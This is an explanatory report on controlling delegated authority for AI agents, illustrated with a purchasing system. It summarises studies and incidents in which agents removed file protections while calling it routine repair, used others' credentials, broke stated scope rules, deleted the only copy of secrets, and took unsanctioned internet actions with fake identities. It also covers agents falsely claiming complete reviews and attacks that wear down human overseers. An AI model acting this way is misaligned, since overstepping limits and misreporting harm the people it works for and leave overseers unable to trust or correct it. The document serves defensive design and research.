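The list of changes can stop orders that the ceiling alone would allow. For example, the purchasing company's permission might cover updates from its current model developer but not a switch to another developer. After a switch, the system suspends the permission even for a 20-euro order, well under the ceiling, because the company never judged how the new model behaves.

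Zhang and Zhang suggest different responses to different changes:

| Change | Purchasing example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The developer replaces the model | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the change is of a type the user accepted |
| Tools | The messaging tool can now accept contracts | Work out what the agent can now do, then narrow its authority or ask for a new, limited permission |
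| Delegation | The agent creates a second sub-agent | Give the sub-agent less authority and tie it to its part of the task |
| Stage of the task | The agent moves from comparing chairs to ordering them | Require separate authority for the new stage |

The problem in the last row can occur even if the agent hasn't changed. A permission that fits one step of the work can be too broad for the next if that step is harder to undo.

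The proof that a changed agent stays under the ceiling assumes that the enforcement point has accurate information about what each request can do. A tool supplier could break that assumption by changing how a tool works on the supplier's own servers while keeping its name and description. The purchasing company can ask its suppliers for notice of such changes and repeat its tests on a schedule in case a supplier forgets.

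### What has to be true when the agent acts

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft lists four conditions that a system should check at the moment of execution:

- *Current authority state*: the permission is in force now, whatever its status when somebody issued it.
- *Current subject agency state*: the person behind the delegation can still direct, confirm or revoke what the agent does.
- *Intent continuity*: the action still serves the purpose for which the person delegated.
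- *Delegation chain validity*: every link from the person to the agent still holds, and nobody along the way has passed on more authority than they had.

Most permission systems take the person's condition for granted. Bucci and colleagues divide it into five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. For example, an agent that pays an elderly man's bills would carry on as before if he were asleep. If he seemed confused, it would continue with payments he had agreed to in advance but would not act on new instructions. If he stopped responding altogether, authority would pass to someone he had named beforehand, much as under a power of attorney.

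This is humane, but it would be hard to build well. Under the draft, systems would infer a person's state from her responses and how they compare with her habits. But someone may answer slowly because she has a new phone, and a system that mistook this for impairment would lock her out of her own affairs. The draft does not specify who should have the authority to decide. A company has an easier task, because it already knows when the manager is on holiday or has resigned, and it can name a deputy for both cases.

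Software can already check permissions and delegation chains. Checking whether an action serves the purpose of the approval is harder, because a credential records what the agent may do but not why. A rough substitute is to link each approval to a task that somebody can close, so that the approval ends when the task does. If a canteen refit were cancelled, closing the task would stop further payments for it. It wouldn't stop the agent from ordering overpriced tiles while the refit was still going ahead.

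### How often should the system ask again?

If the system asked the clerk or the manager to renew consent before every action, they would soon click without reading. They might also stop the requests by granting a broad permission. Bucci and colleagues call this the rational response, but it leaves the company with the kind of permission that goes out of date.

Checks that need no human judgement should run before every order, because they take up nobody's attention. An enforcement point can compare version numbers, look up revocations and confirm that the task is still open. Narrowing an agent's authority needs no fresh consent either, and Zhang and Zhang allow it freely. They explicitly do not want a new dialog after every update to a model or its instructions.

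Besides orders that are unusual or hard to reverse, it's worth interrupting someone only when the agent can now do something the policy's author never considered, or when a fact that mattered to an approval has changed. Even then, whether to interrupt should depend on the stakes. If the price of a box of pens rises by ten cents, the company can let the order through under a rule that allows small increases. But if the price of the chairs rises from 400 to 460 euros each, the manager should hear about it, because the total has gone from 8,000 to 9,200 euros.

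The wording of the request matters too. "Approve order for 20 chairs?" looks exactly like the request he approved yesterday. "You approved 8,000 euros for these chairs, and they now cost 9,200" gives him a reason to stop and lets him decide in a few seconds.

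## How can an AI system widen its own authority?

Self-escalation occurs when an AI system gains or uses more authority than its principal delegated to it, with or without an attacker. It differs from the use of a stale permission, which somebody did once grant.

AI agents have already widened their own authority. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, described 44 incidents, including privilege escalation, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report counted only known incidents involving agents that AI developers use internally, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is.

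### Five routes to more authority

| Route | In the purchasing system | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a broader grant | Several orders are waiting for the manager, so the agent asks him for a standing limit of 20,000 euros | A manager who agrees without looking closely |
| Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs | The agent has to look up an account number and opens the register with the administrator's login, which it found in a shared folder | A stronger tool or credential within reach |
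| Changing the rules that govern it | The agent edits the policy so that a 6,000-euro copier no longer needs approval | Write access to the policy |
| Passing wider authority to a sub-agent | The agent gives the sub-agent its own payment credential, although the job is only to read the mailbox | A credential that the agent can pass on |
| Doing unrequested extra work | The clerk asks what ten chairs would cost, and the agent orders them | A permission that happens to cover the extra step |

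None of these routes needs an attacker or a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with the user's), although a prompt injection can set off any of them. In every row, the agent may simply be trying to help the clerk. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call this overeagerness, where a model pursues the user's own goal but goes further than a reasonable user would expect.

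An agent with a misaligned goal might instead copy the administrator's login for some later purpose and leave this out of its report to the clerk. It would then be collecting authority that no current order requires.

An attacker adds the most risk when a sub-agent has too much authority. For example, a sub-agent with a payment credential might never use it on its own, but if it reads email from strangers, one of them could get it to make a payment.

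An enforcement point can block a change to the policy whatever caused the agent to attempt it. The cause matters more when a company relies on written instructions or on reading the log. An overeager agent will often follow a clear rule and has no reason to hide what it did.

### Attenuation along a delegation chain

The attenuation rule has a compact form:

scope(*k*+1) ⊆ scope(*k*)

Here scope(*k*) is the set of actions open to the party at position *k* in the chain, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The purchasing chain starts with the clerk at position 0:

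- scope(0), the clerk: place orders up to 5,000 euros, read the purchasing mailbox, look up past orders.
- scope(1), the purchasing agent: place orders up to 5,000 euros, read the purchasing mailbox.
- scope(2), the sub-agent: read the purchasing mailbox.

If the sub-agent creates a helper to translate one supplier's emails, scope(3) might contain only the right to read those emails. Each scope lies inside the one before it, so scope(3) also lies inside scope(0). The system therefore only has to check each new link when it is created. If the sub-agent tries to place an order, the enforcement point blocks the order because ordering is in scope(0) and scope(1) but not in scope(2).

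The rule scope(2) ⊆ scope(1) still allows an agent to give its sub-agent everything it has, including the right to place orders. Attenuation therefore has to be combined with least privilege, so that whoever creates a sub-agent states its job and the system grants only what that job needs. The agent also has to divide its budget between its sub-agents. If it may spend 5,000 euros a week and gives two sub-agents 5,000 each, neither has more than the agent had, but together they can spend twice as much.

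The usual tools for limiting access don't suit chains of agents well. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets someone give an application limited access to her account with another service without sharing her password. The limits are "scopes", permissions for actions listed in advance. Ibrahim and Li point out that a chain of agents would need several nested access tokens, and that an agent can come up with actions nobody listed. They find it more practical to restrict the resources an agent can touch, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. The purchasing company could likewise name the one mailbox and the one order book that its agent may use. The company would still need its limits on amounts, because an agent can do a lot of damage with one order book.

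### Why no agent may alter its own policy

Attenuation compares each scope with the one above it, but this offers little protection if an agent can rewrite its own scope. Suppose the company keeps its policy in a folder that the purchasing agent can write to. The agent raises its limit to 10,000 euros and then orders the copier for 6,000. The enforcement point reads the new limit and allows the order, and the log records an ordinary purchase.

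So attenuation needs a companion rule that no agent may alter the policy that governs it. Attenuation alone doesn't prevent this. The administrator has the right to edit the policy, so if he asked the purchasing agent to help with his paperwork, he could pass that right to it without breaking scope(*k*+1) ⊆ scope(*k*). The rule should also cover the agent's sub-agents and any other agent it can instruct, or two agents could raise each other's limits.

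Zhang and Zhang build this rule into their design, where only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling on the agent's authority. They also address a less obvious risk, that an agent can influence its own limits by supplying the evidence for raising them. A company might reasonably give an agent more freedom after a run of good results, but the test results and error counts often come from the same session that would gain that freedom.

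They answer that such evidence can unlock authority below the ceiling but can never raise the ceiling. For example, the company might start the purchasing agent at 1,000 euros and let it reach the agreed 5,000 after fifty orders without a complaint. If the agent reports all fifty itself, the company should assume that it could reach 5,000 at any time. A stricter guarantee would require evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a fresh signature from a person or a test that somebody else runs. For the same reason, a manager considering a request for a higher limit should read the order history in the log instead of the agent's summary.

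### Do agents remove protections they run into?

Lim and Neo tested something close to this. They took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent, cut each off partway, and had another AI model play both the user and the computer from that point. They steered the sessions into three situations and tried each with three models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a total of 900 runs.

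In one situation, the agent had to change a file and found it write-protected. Agents removed or got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, depending on the model. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the protection as deliberate but described each step of removing it as a routine repair, so someone reading the log would have thought the agent was fixing a file.

A file might be write-protected by mistake, so the researchers repeated the runs with an explicit rule in the project's instructions against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped doing so completely. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and looked for a way around it.

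A sentence of instructions clearly helps a lot, but it is a poor substitute for keeping the policy where the agent's credential gives it no write access, because 13 in 100 is far too many for a file that sets spending limits. The test used files of program code on a simulated computer, so the rates for real policy files could be quite different. The same AI model also steered the runs and judged them. A person checked ten of its verdicts on write-protected files, was able to decide eight, and agreed with the model on all eight.

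### Limits that hold when the model fails

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and they count a system as well governed only if the agent still can't exceed what a person delegated to it. This standard also covers cases without an attacker, because a limit that holds against a hijacked model will also hold against an overeager one.

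They consider four threats:

- a confused deputy
- the theft and reuse of a token
- escalation through prompt injection
- a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its job needs

From these they derive eight requirements:

| Requirement | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every order leads back to the clerk who granted the authority |
| Attenuation | The sub-agent never gets more authority than the agent |
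| Credentials bound to their holder | A copy of the agent's token fails when another program presents it |
| Short-lived credentials | The token expires soon after the agent receives it |
| Key rotation | The system regularly replaces its secret keys |
| Revocation that spreads | When the agent loses a right, its sub-agents lose it too |
| A tamper-evident log | Nobody can change the record of an order without leaving a trace |
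| Enforcement outside the model | The enforcement point decides, whatever the model outputs |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider it most important to enforce limits outside the model. If the model sets the limits, anyone who controls the model can change them.

They checked the default settings of four widely used frameworks against these eight requirements. They ran a test scenario in LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met five. It did not meet the other two, attenuation and a tamper-evident log. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't claim to be authorisation systems, so their gaps are less a defect than work left to whoever builds on them.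 A company that buys a purchasing agent should ask the seller who implemented the missing controls.

The two researchers then wrote a small broker, a program that every tool request must pass through. Each time an agent delegates, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent. They tested it in 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions when agents passed on one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

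The size of that fall depends mostly on how the researchers set up the test. The sub-tasks they generated averaged 1.5 actions, and the broker allowed exactly those. If the sub-tasks had needed 40 actions each, a compromised sub-agent could have reached 40. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the finding that the number of actions a compromised sub-agent can reach stays the same however many tools the company adds. That is an advantage over a shared credential, which becomes more dangerous with every new tool.

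The test did not use a live language model, and the researchers have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product that applies the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the frameworks lack them. Others can check the comparison of frameworks fairly easily because it covers specific published versions.

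Even a perfect broker would not prevent misuse inside the granted scope, such as an unnecessary order with a registered supplier. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, found the same gap. Access controls determine whether an agent may take a type of action, but not whether anyone wants that action now. None of the access-control papers reviewed dealt with agents that do permitted things nobody asked for.

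### How often do agents do more than people ask?

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured overreach by coding agents in about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios. Each request was harmless, and the agent could complete it without overstepping. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, that the request did not authorise even by implication. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to tidy a messy folder that held obvious rubbish and the only copy of passwords and keys for a live system. Three of the four products they tested deleted that copy.

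They ran three of the models in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The software around the model mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. Asking does not seem to have reduced performance much, since OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the other tools, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. A company buying such a system can act on this, because it can choose how often the software stops to ask even if it can't retrain the model.

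Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may do. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, with and without a statement of the authorised scope, and ran them in Claude Code. Removing the statement raised the overeager rate from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, this set was small and hand-picked. In the larger set, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points.

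The rates may be a little high, because people who re-examined 50 of the runs rejected about a quarter of the cases the automatic judge had flagged. The rejected cases were all in one type of scenario.

In some of Lim and Neo's more recent runs, the user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. The agents should only have answered, but they edited, created or deleted files in 6% to 31% of these runs, and Kimi K3 did so most often. In one run, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had made a design choice, and it agreed that the choice was wrong and edited three files. Some of the counted edits affected only comments or documentation. Judging by a small sample, a reviewer who ignored such edits would have confirmed only about 55% of the flagged runs.

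In the remaining situation, a service rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of runs. This probably understates the risk, because in some runs the agent never found the file. The purchasing company can avoid the problem by keeping the administrator's login out of shared folders.

### When the only way to finish is forbidden

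In most of those runs, the agent could have done its job without overstepping. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when it can't. In its 30 security-testing tasks, none of which involves an attacker, a client states what the agent may touch, and the agent can reach the goal only by breaking that rule. In one task, the agent needed information from a support ticket that it had no right to read. It could gain that right by making itself the ticket's owner, but the client's rules forbade any change of ownership.

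Across eight models, agents broke the stated rules in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. This estimate relies partly on an AI judge that sometimes flagged innocent runs. The firmest figures are the 4.4% to 32.2% of runs in which the agent handed over information it could have obtained only by breaking the rules. Caldwell and colleagues describe the 13% to 66% range as an upper bound on how often agents would break the rules if they also had a permitted route.

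More capable models were not consistently worse at following restrictions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 percentage points more of the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no restrictions, and it followed the restrictions 35.6 points more often when there were. A buyer therefore can't predict from a model's general ability how well it will follow restrictions, and has to test that separately.

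The purchasing agent will sometimes get an impossible request too, such as a desk for 200 euros when no registered supplier sells one. The company should accept "I can't do this within the rules" as a result and give the agent an easy way to report it to the clerk. A tester can make the same request in a copy of the system and confirm that the agent reports the problem without adding a supplier or ordering a more expensive desk.

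### The UK runs of July 2026

The most serious published case of agents overstepping with no attacker involved comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

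Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The actions were closely connected, and most came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

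To measure what the models could do at full strength, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public can't buy the models in that configuration. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, much as in ScopeBench. But agents overstepped in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

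AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or specifically told them not to. AISI is still unsure how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. No person had delegated those accounts, so they would not appear in any delegation record. The attenuation rule alone can't catch this, because it applies only to authority passed along the recorded chain. An enforcement point could catch it by refusing any credential the company did not issue.

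The figure of 10 runs in 122 is weak evidence of how often agents do this elsewhere. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one in 47,000 runs. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because AISI also counted failed attempts and deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's agents got online through a configuration error. Still, the figures differ so much that neither would be a sensible estimate for an office purchasing agent.

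It is also unclear whether the problem is fading. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised that they were in a test. If they recognised the test, a purchasing agent might behave well in the company's trials and less well with real suppliers.

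AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, but the access allowed much more than that. It is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. The purchasing company can likewise let its sub-agent connect only to the mail server and the purchasing agent. The sub-agent could still misread an email or misjudge whether it was in a test, but it could not contact anyone else.

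## How can the people who oversee the system be attacked or worn down?

Many of the purchasing company's safeguards depend on people. The manager approves orders above 5,000 euros, the finance director checks new suppliers, and the administrator telephones a supplier before changing its account number. Anyone who can deceive, threaten, bribe or exhaust these overseers can get past the safeguards without tampering with the software.

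Ditz and colleagues argue that debates about human oversight have mostly focused on whether it works and neglected whether it is secure. Oversight gives attackers new targets, such as a login with far-reaching powers, the software that shows overseers what the AI system is doing, and the connection they use to intervene. Suppose the company used to refuse every order above 5,000 euros and now lets the manager approve them. It can now buy an expensive copier, but a thief with the manager's password can also release an order for 50,000 euros. The approval step may still be worth having, but the team has to include it in the threat model.

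### Four things an attacker can take from an overseer

Ditz and colleagues identify threats to each of their four conditions for effective oversight and propose countermeasures:

| Condition | Threats | In the purchasing system | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: she knows enough about the AI system and about what her interventions will do | Falsified information, such as altered logs or planted instructions that change the AI's behaviour unnoticed; an attack that takes her software offline | The manager's screen shows the registered account, but the order contains another | Encrypted connections, records of the system's components and training data, filters against hostile traffic |
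| Power to intervene: her commands change what the AI system does | Loss of access, because someone has cut off her network or the AI system can override her | The manager presses "stop" and the agent goes on ordering | Monitoring for break-ins, filters against hostile traffic |
| Control over her own actions: nobody else decides what she does | Impersonation with stolen credentials; coercion | Someone threatens the manager's family unless he approves an order | Practice in spotting false messages, a procedure for reporting threats, a secure whistleblowing channel |
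| Right intentions: she wants what the oversight is meant to achieve | Bribery; a hostile person in the job | A supplier pays the manager 500 euros for each approval | Rules on conflicts of interest, compulsory disclosure, anti-bribery training |

Ditz and colleagues analysed an abstract system. They did not attack any overseers or test any countermeasures, so a company can't learn from their work how often bribes succeed or how much training helps.

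Impersonation can reasonably be counted as a loss of the overseer's self-control, because the system records the impostor's actions as the overseer's. But a remedy for impersonation may not work for coercion. A second proof of identity at login helps a manager whose password has been stolen, but not one acting under threat, who can supply the proof himself. Requiring a second person's approval helps in both cases.

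Training also seems a weak answer to bribery, since a manager who takes 500 euros per order already knows that he shouldn't. A second approver would make the bribe more expensive. The company also needs a log that neither approver can alter, because a bribed or coerced overseer may try to hide what he did, as Ditz and colleagues point out.

The paper mentions that fatigue can weaken an overseer's self-control. The denial-of-service attacks it describes target computers and networks, but a person can also receive more requests than she can handle.

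### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The best-known figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%.

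A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. To test how closely people look, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

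Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most approval requests, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. If the figures are roughly right, fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests.

Some people turn off approval requests because they find them disruptive. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

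Software that learns from past approvals can make this worse. Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, sometimes because they were short of time. If the manager did the same because he was tired, and the purchasing system treated those approvals as his preferences, it would give the agent more freedom.

An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to induce it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated one such attack. The simulated reviewer catches a harmful action with probability

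*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of requests she has already handled and *C* is the number she can handle before she tires. If *C* is 25, she catches everything at first, half of the harmful actions after 50 requests, and one in five after 65.

Suppose an attacker puts 50 harmless actions ahead of a harmful one. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, she has handled about 44 when the harmful one arrives, and she approves it about 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26%, she has handled 13 and catches it. With enough harmless actions the attack works in both cases, but it takes about twice as many to start working in the second. These results follow from the assumed formula, and Turan presents them as a reason to study real reviewers.

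The purchasing team can write approval fatigue up like any other abuse case:

| Field | The manager approves a bad order because he has too many to read |
|---|---|
| Actor | Possibly nobody, since the agent may propose the order by mistake. An outsider can make it more likely by causing extra requests |
| Authority held | None. An outsider only has to send email that the sub-agent reads |
| Precondition | The manager gets more requests than he can examine, and nearly all are harmless |
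| Harm | The company pays for something he would have refused if he had read the request |
| Rule broken | A person must judge every order above 5,000 euros |
| Safeguard | The enforcement point settles routine requests by fixed rules and limits how many reach the manager in a day. The rest wait or go to his deputy, and none goes through automatically |
| Test | In a copy of the system with a dummy payment service, a tester adds faulty orders at the start and end of a busy day and counts how many the manager refuses. He must still approve the sound ones |
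| Owner | The finance director, who can change the rules that decide which requests the manager sees |

The daily limit lets someone who floods the queue delay legitimate orders, but for most purchases, a late delivery does less harm than a fraudulent payment.

### Would fewer requests help?

Suppose the manager gets 200 requests in a week, two of them harmful, and he catches half of the harmful ones. On average, one gets through. Now suppose that fixed rules settle 180 of the harmless requests. He has time to read the remaining 20 and catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, so on average 0.2 get through, or one every five weeks. These figures are invented, and they assume that the rules never settle a harmful request. The last column below drops that assumption:

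| | He sees all 200 | He sees 20, including both harmful ones | He sees 20, including one harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he catches a harmful request he sees | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful requests caught, on average | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Harmful requests that get through, on average | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

If the rules let one harmful request past him, the company is slightly worse off than when he saw everything. With these figures, the rules have to send him more than 56% of the harmful requests for the change to help, because 0.56 × 0.9 is about 0.5.

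The other assumption is that he reads more carefully when he has less to read, and there is some evidence against it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, a model screened the actions first and sent them ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so removing almost half of the requests did not make people stricter.

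A third group wrote standing rules in advance, and usually chose to have the agent ask them. They saw about 11 requests each and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Their own rules determined which actions they saw, so this figure can't be compared directly with the others. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, and some participants may have been happy with the extra help. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that the manager would catch nine in ten just because he had only 20 requests to read.

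### When the agent's own report misleads

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to compare offers from ten suppliers. The agent opens six, picks the cheapest of those and tells the manager, "I compared all ten offers." The manager approves an 8,000-euro order based on this false claim, although no outsider has interfered.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overstate how much they have reviewed. They had agents built on 12 models review collections of files, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In about 80% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Nobody had pressured the agents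 or told them to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

The tasks were all file reviews, so the rates may not apply to purchasing. User complaints show that the problem also occurs outside such tests. In one report paraphrased in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found it had left one unchanged. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted after a user challenged them. Some of these claims came with real changes and passing tests, which makes them harder to doubt.

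In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) thinks the risk is greatest when the process that benefits from a conclusion also produces the evidence for it, as when an agent picks a supplier and then writes the case for it. Dykstra also warns that a fluent explanation can lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence.

### What the overseer needs to see instead

A full list of the agent's steps is a poor substitute for a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. Participants found the step-by-step record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One participant trusted a record of the agent putting three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two. But with shorter overviews, people accepted wrong answers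 when the agent's general approach looked reasonable.

The researchers then built a display that set out the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. But it does suggest that rearranging the agent's account isn't enough, and that the manager also needs facts from sources the agent can't write to:

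| The agent's summary | What the manager needs to see | Where the screen gets it |
|---|---|---|
| "I compared all ten offers" | The agent opened six of the ten | The mail server's log |
| "Payment to the usual supplier" | The recipient, account number and amount | The order and the register |
| "Delivery in March is fine" | The clerk never gave a date, so this is an assumption | The clerk's original request |
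| "We can always cancel" | Cancellation is free until Friday and costs 800 euros after that | The supplier's contract |

The first row is the easiest to automate because a program can compare the list of offers with the log, much as Smyth and colleagues did with files. The third row is harder to automate because an agent may not detect its own assumption, and someone has to compare the order with the request. A form with a delivery date field would avoid that particular problem.

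### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

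The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A company's agent for sorting job applications would count as high-risk, but its agent for ordering office supplies probably would not.

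Article 14 covers overseers' understanding and their power to intervene quite fully, but it doesn't mention bribery or threats. Ditz and colleagues expect overseers to become more attractive targets as rules like this make oversight more common. A company that installs an approval screen and a stop button could claim to comply even if its manager approves everything without reading it. A regulator could object on the basis of the word "effectively" in the article, provided somebody has measured which problems the manager catches.

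### Does an approval step create false confidence?

An approval step might do more harm than good if everyone relaxes because a person has checked the order. The clearest evidence for this worry comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

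Anthropic's experiment also suggests that people may add little as a backup to a good automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%.

The main counterargument is that these studies mostly tested people in poor conditions, and that fewer, better-informed approvals can still work. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. Many who reject a plan probably just want a different one, but they are evidently reading the plans. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervision made people less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped an agent that did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page.

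Feedback may also help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects before they saw the results of their first three tasks and 51% afterwards, although practice could explain some of the increase. The extra care may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between.

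The objection holds for approval steps that nobody tests, and most of the evidence for the reply is indirect. None of these experiments shows a person catching nine in ten harmful requests under realistic conditions. The company is therefore safer treating the manager's approval as an additional check and keeping the limits that work without him, such as the register of accounts and the cap on total spending. It can use the planted orders from its abuse case to decide how much to rely on him. If he refuses nine of ten, it can reasonably let him approve a copier alone. If he refuses two, it should lower the amount he can approve alone and give him fewer requests and better information before testing him again.

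## Which abuse cases do threat models tend to miss?

The purchasing company can plant faulty orders to learn how many its manager misses, but only for the kinds of fault its team has thought of. If nobody has written down an abuse case, nobody tests for it or is responsible for it. Researchers have measured how many threats analysts overlook in ordinary software, and recent work on AI agents gives some idea of which ones.

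### How many threats do analysts find?

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, tested STRIDE with 57 computer science students in the last year of a master's degree. The main part of the study covered 41 of them, in ten teams. Each team received about 50 pages of documentation for a system that newspapers use to publish online. The team drew a data flow diagram and searched for threats with the checklists in the reference book on STRIDE. Two security experts then marked the reports and calculated two scores:

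precision = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

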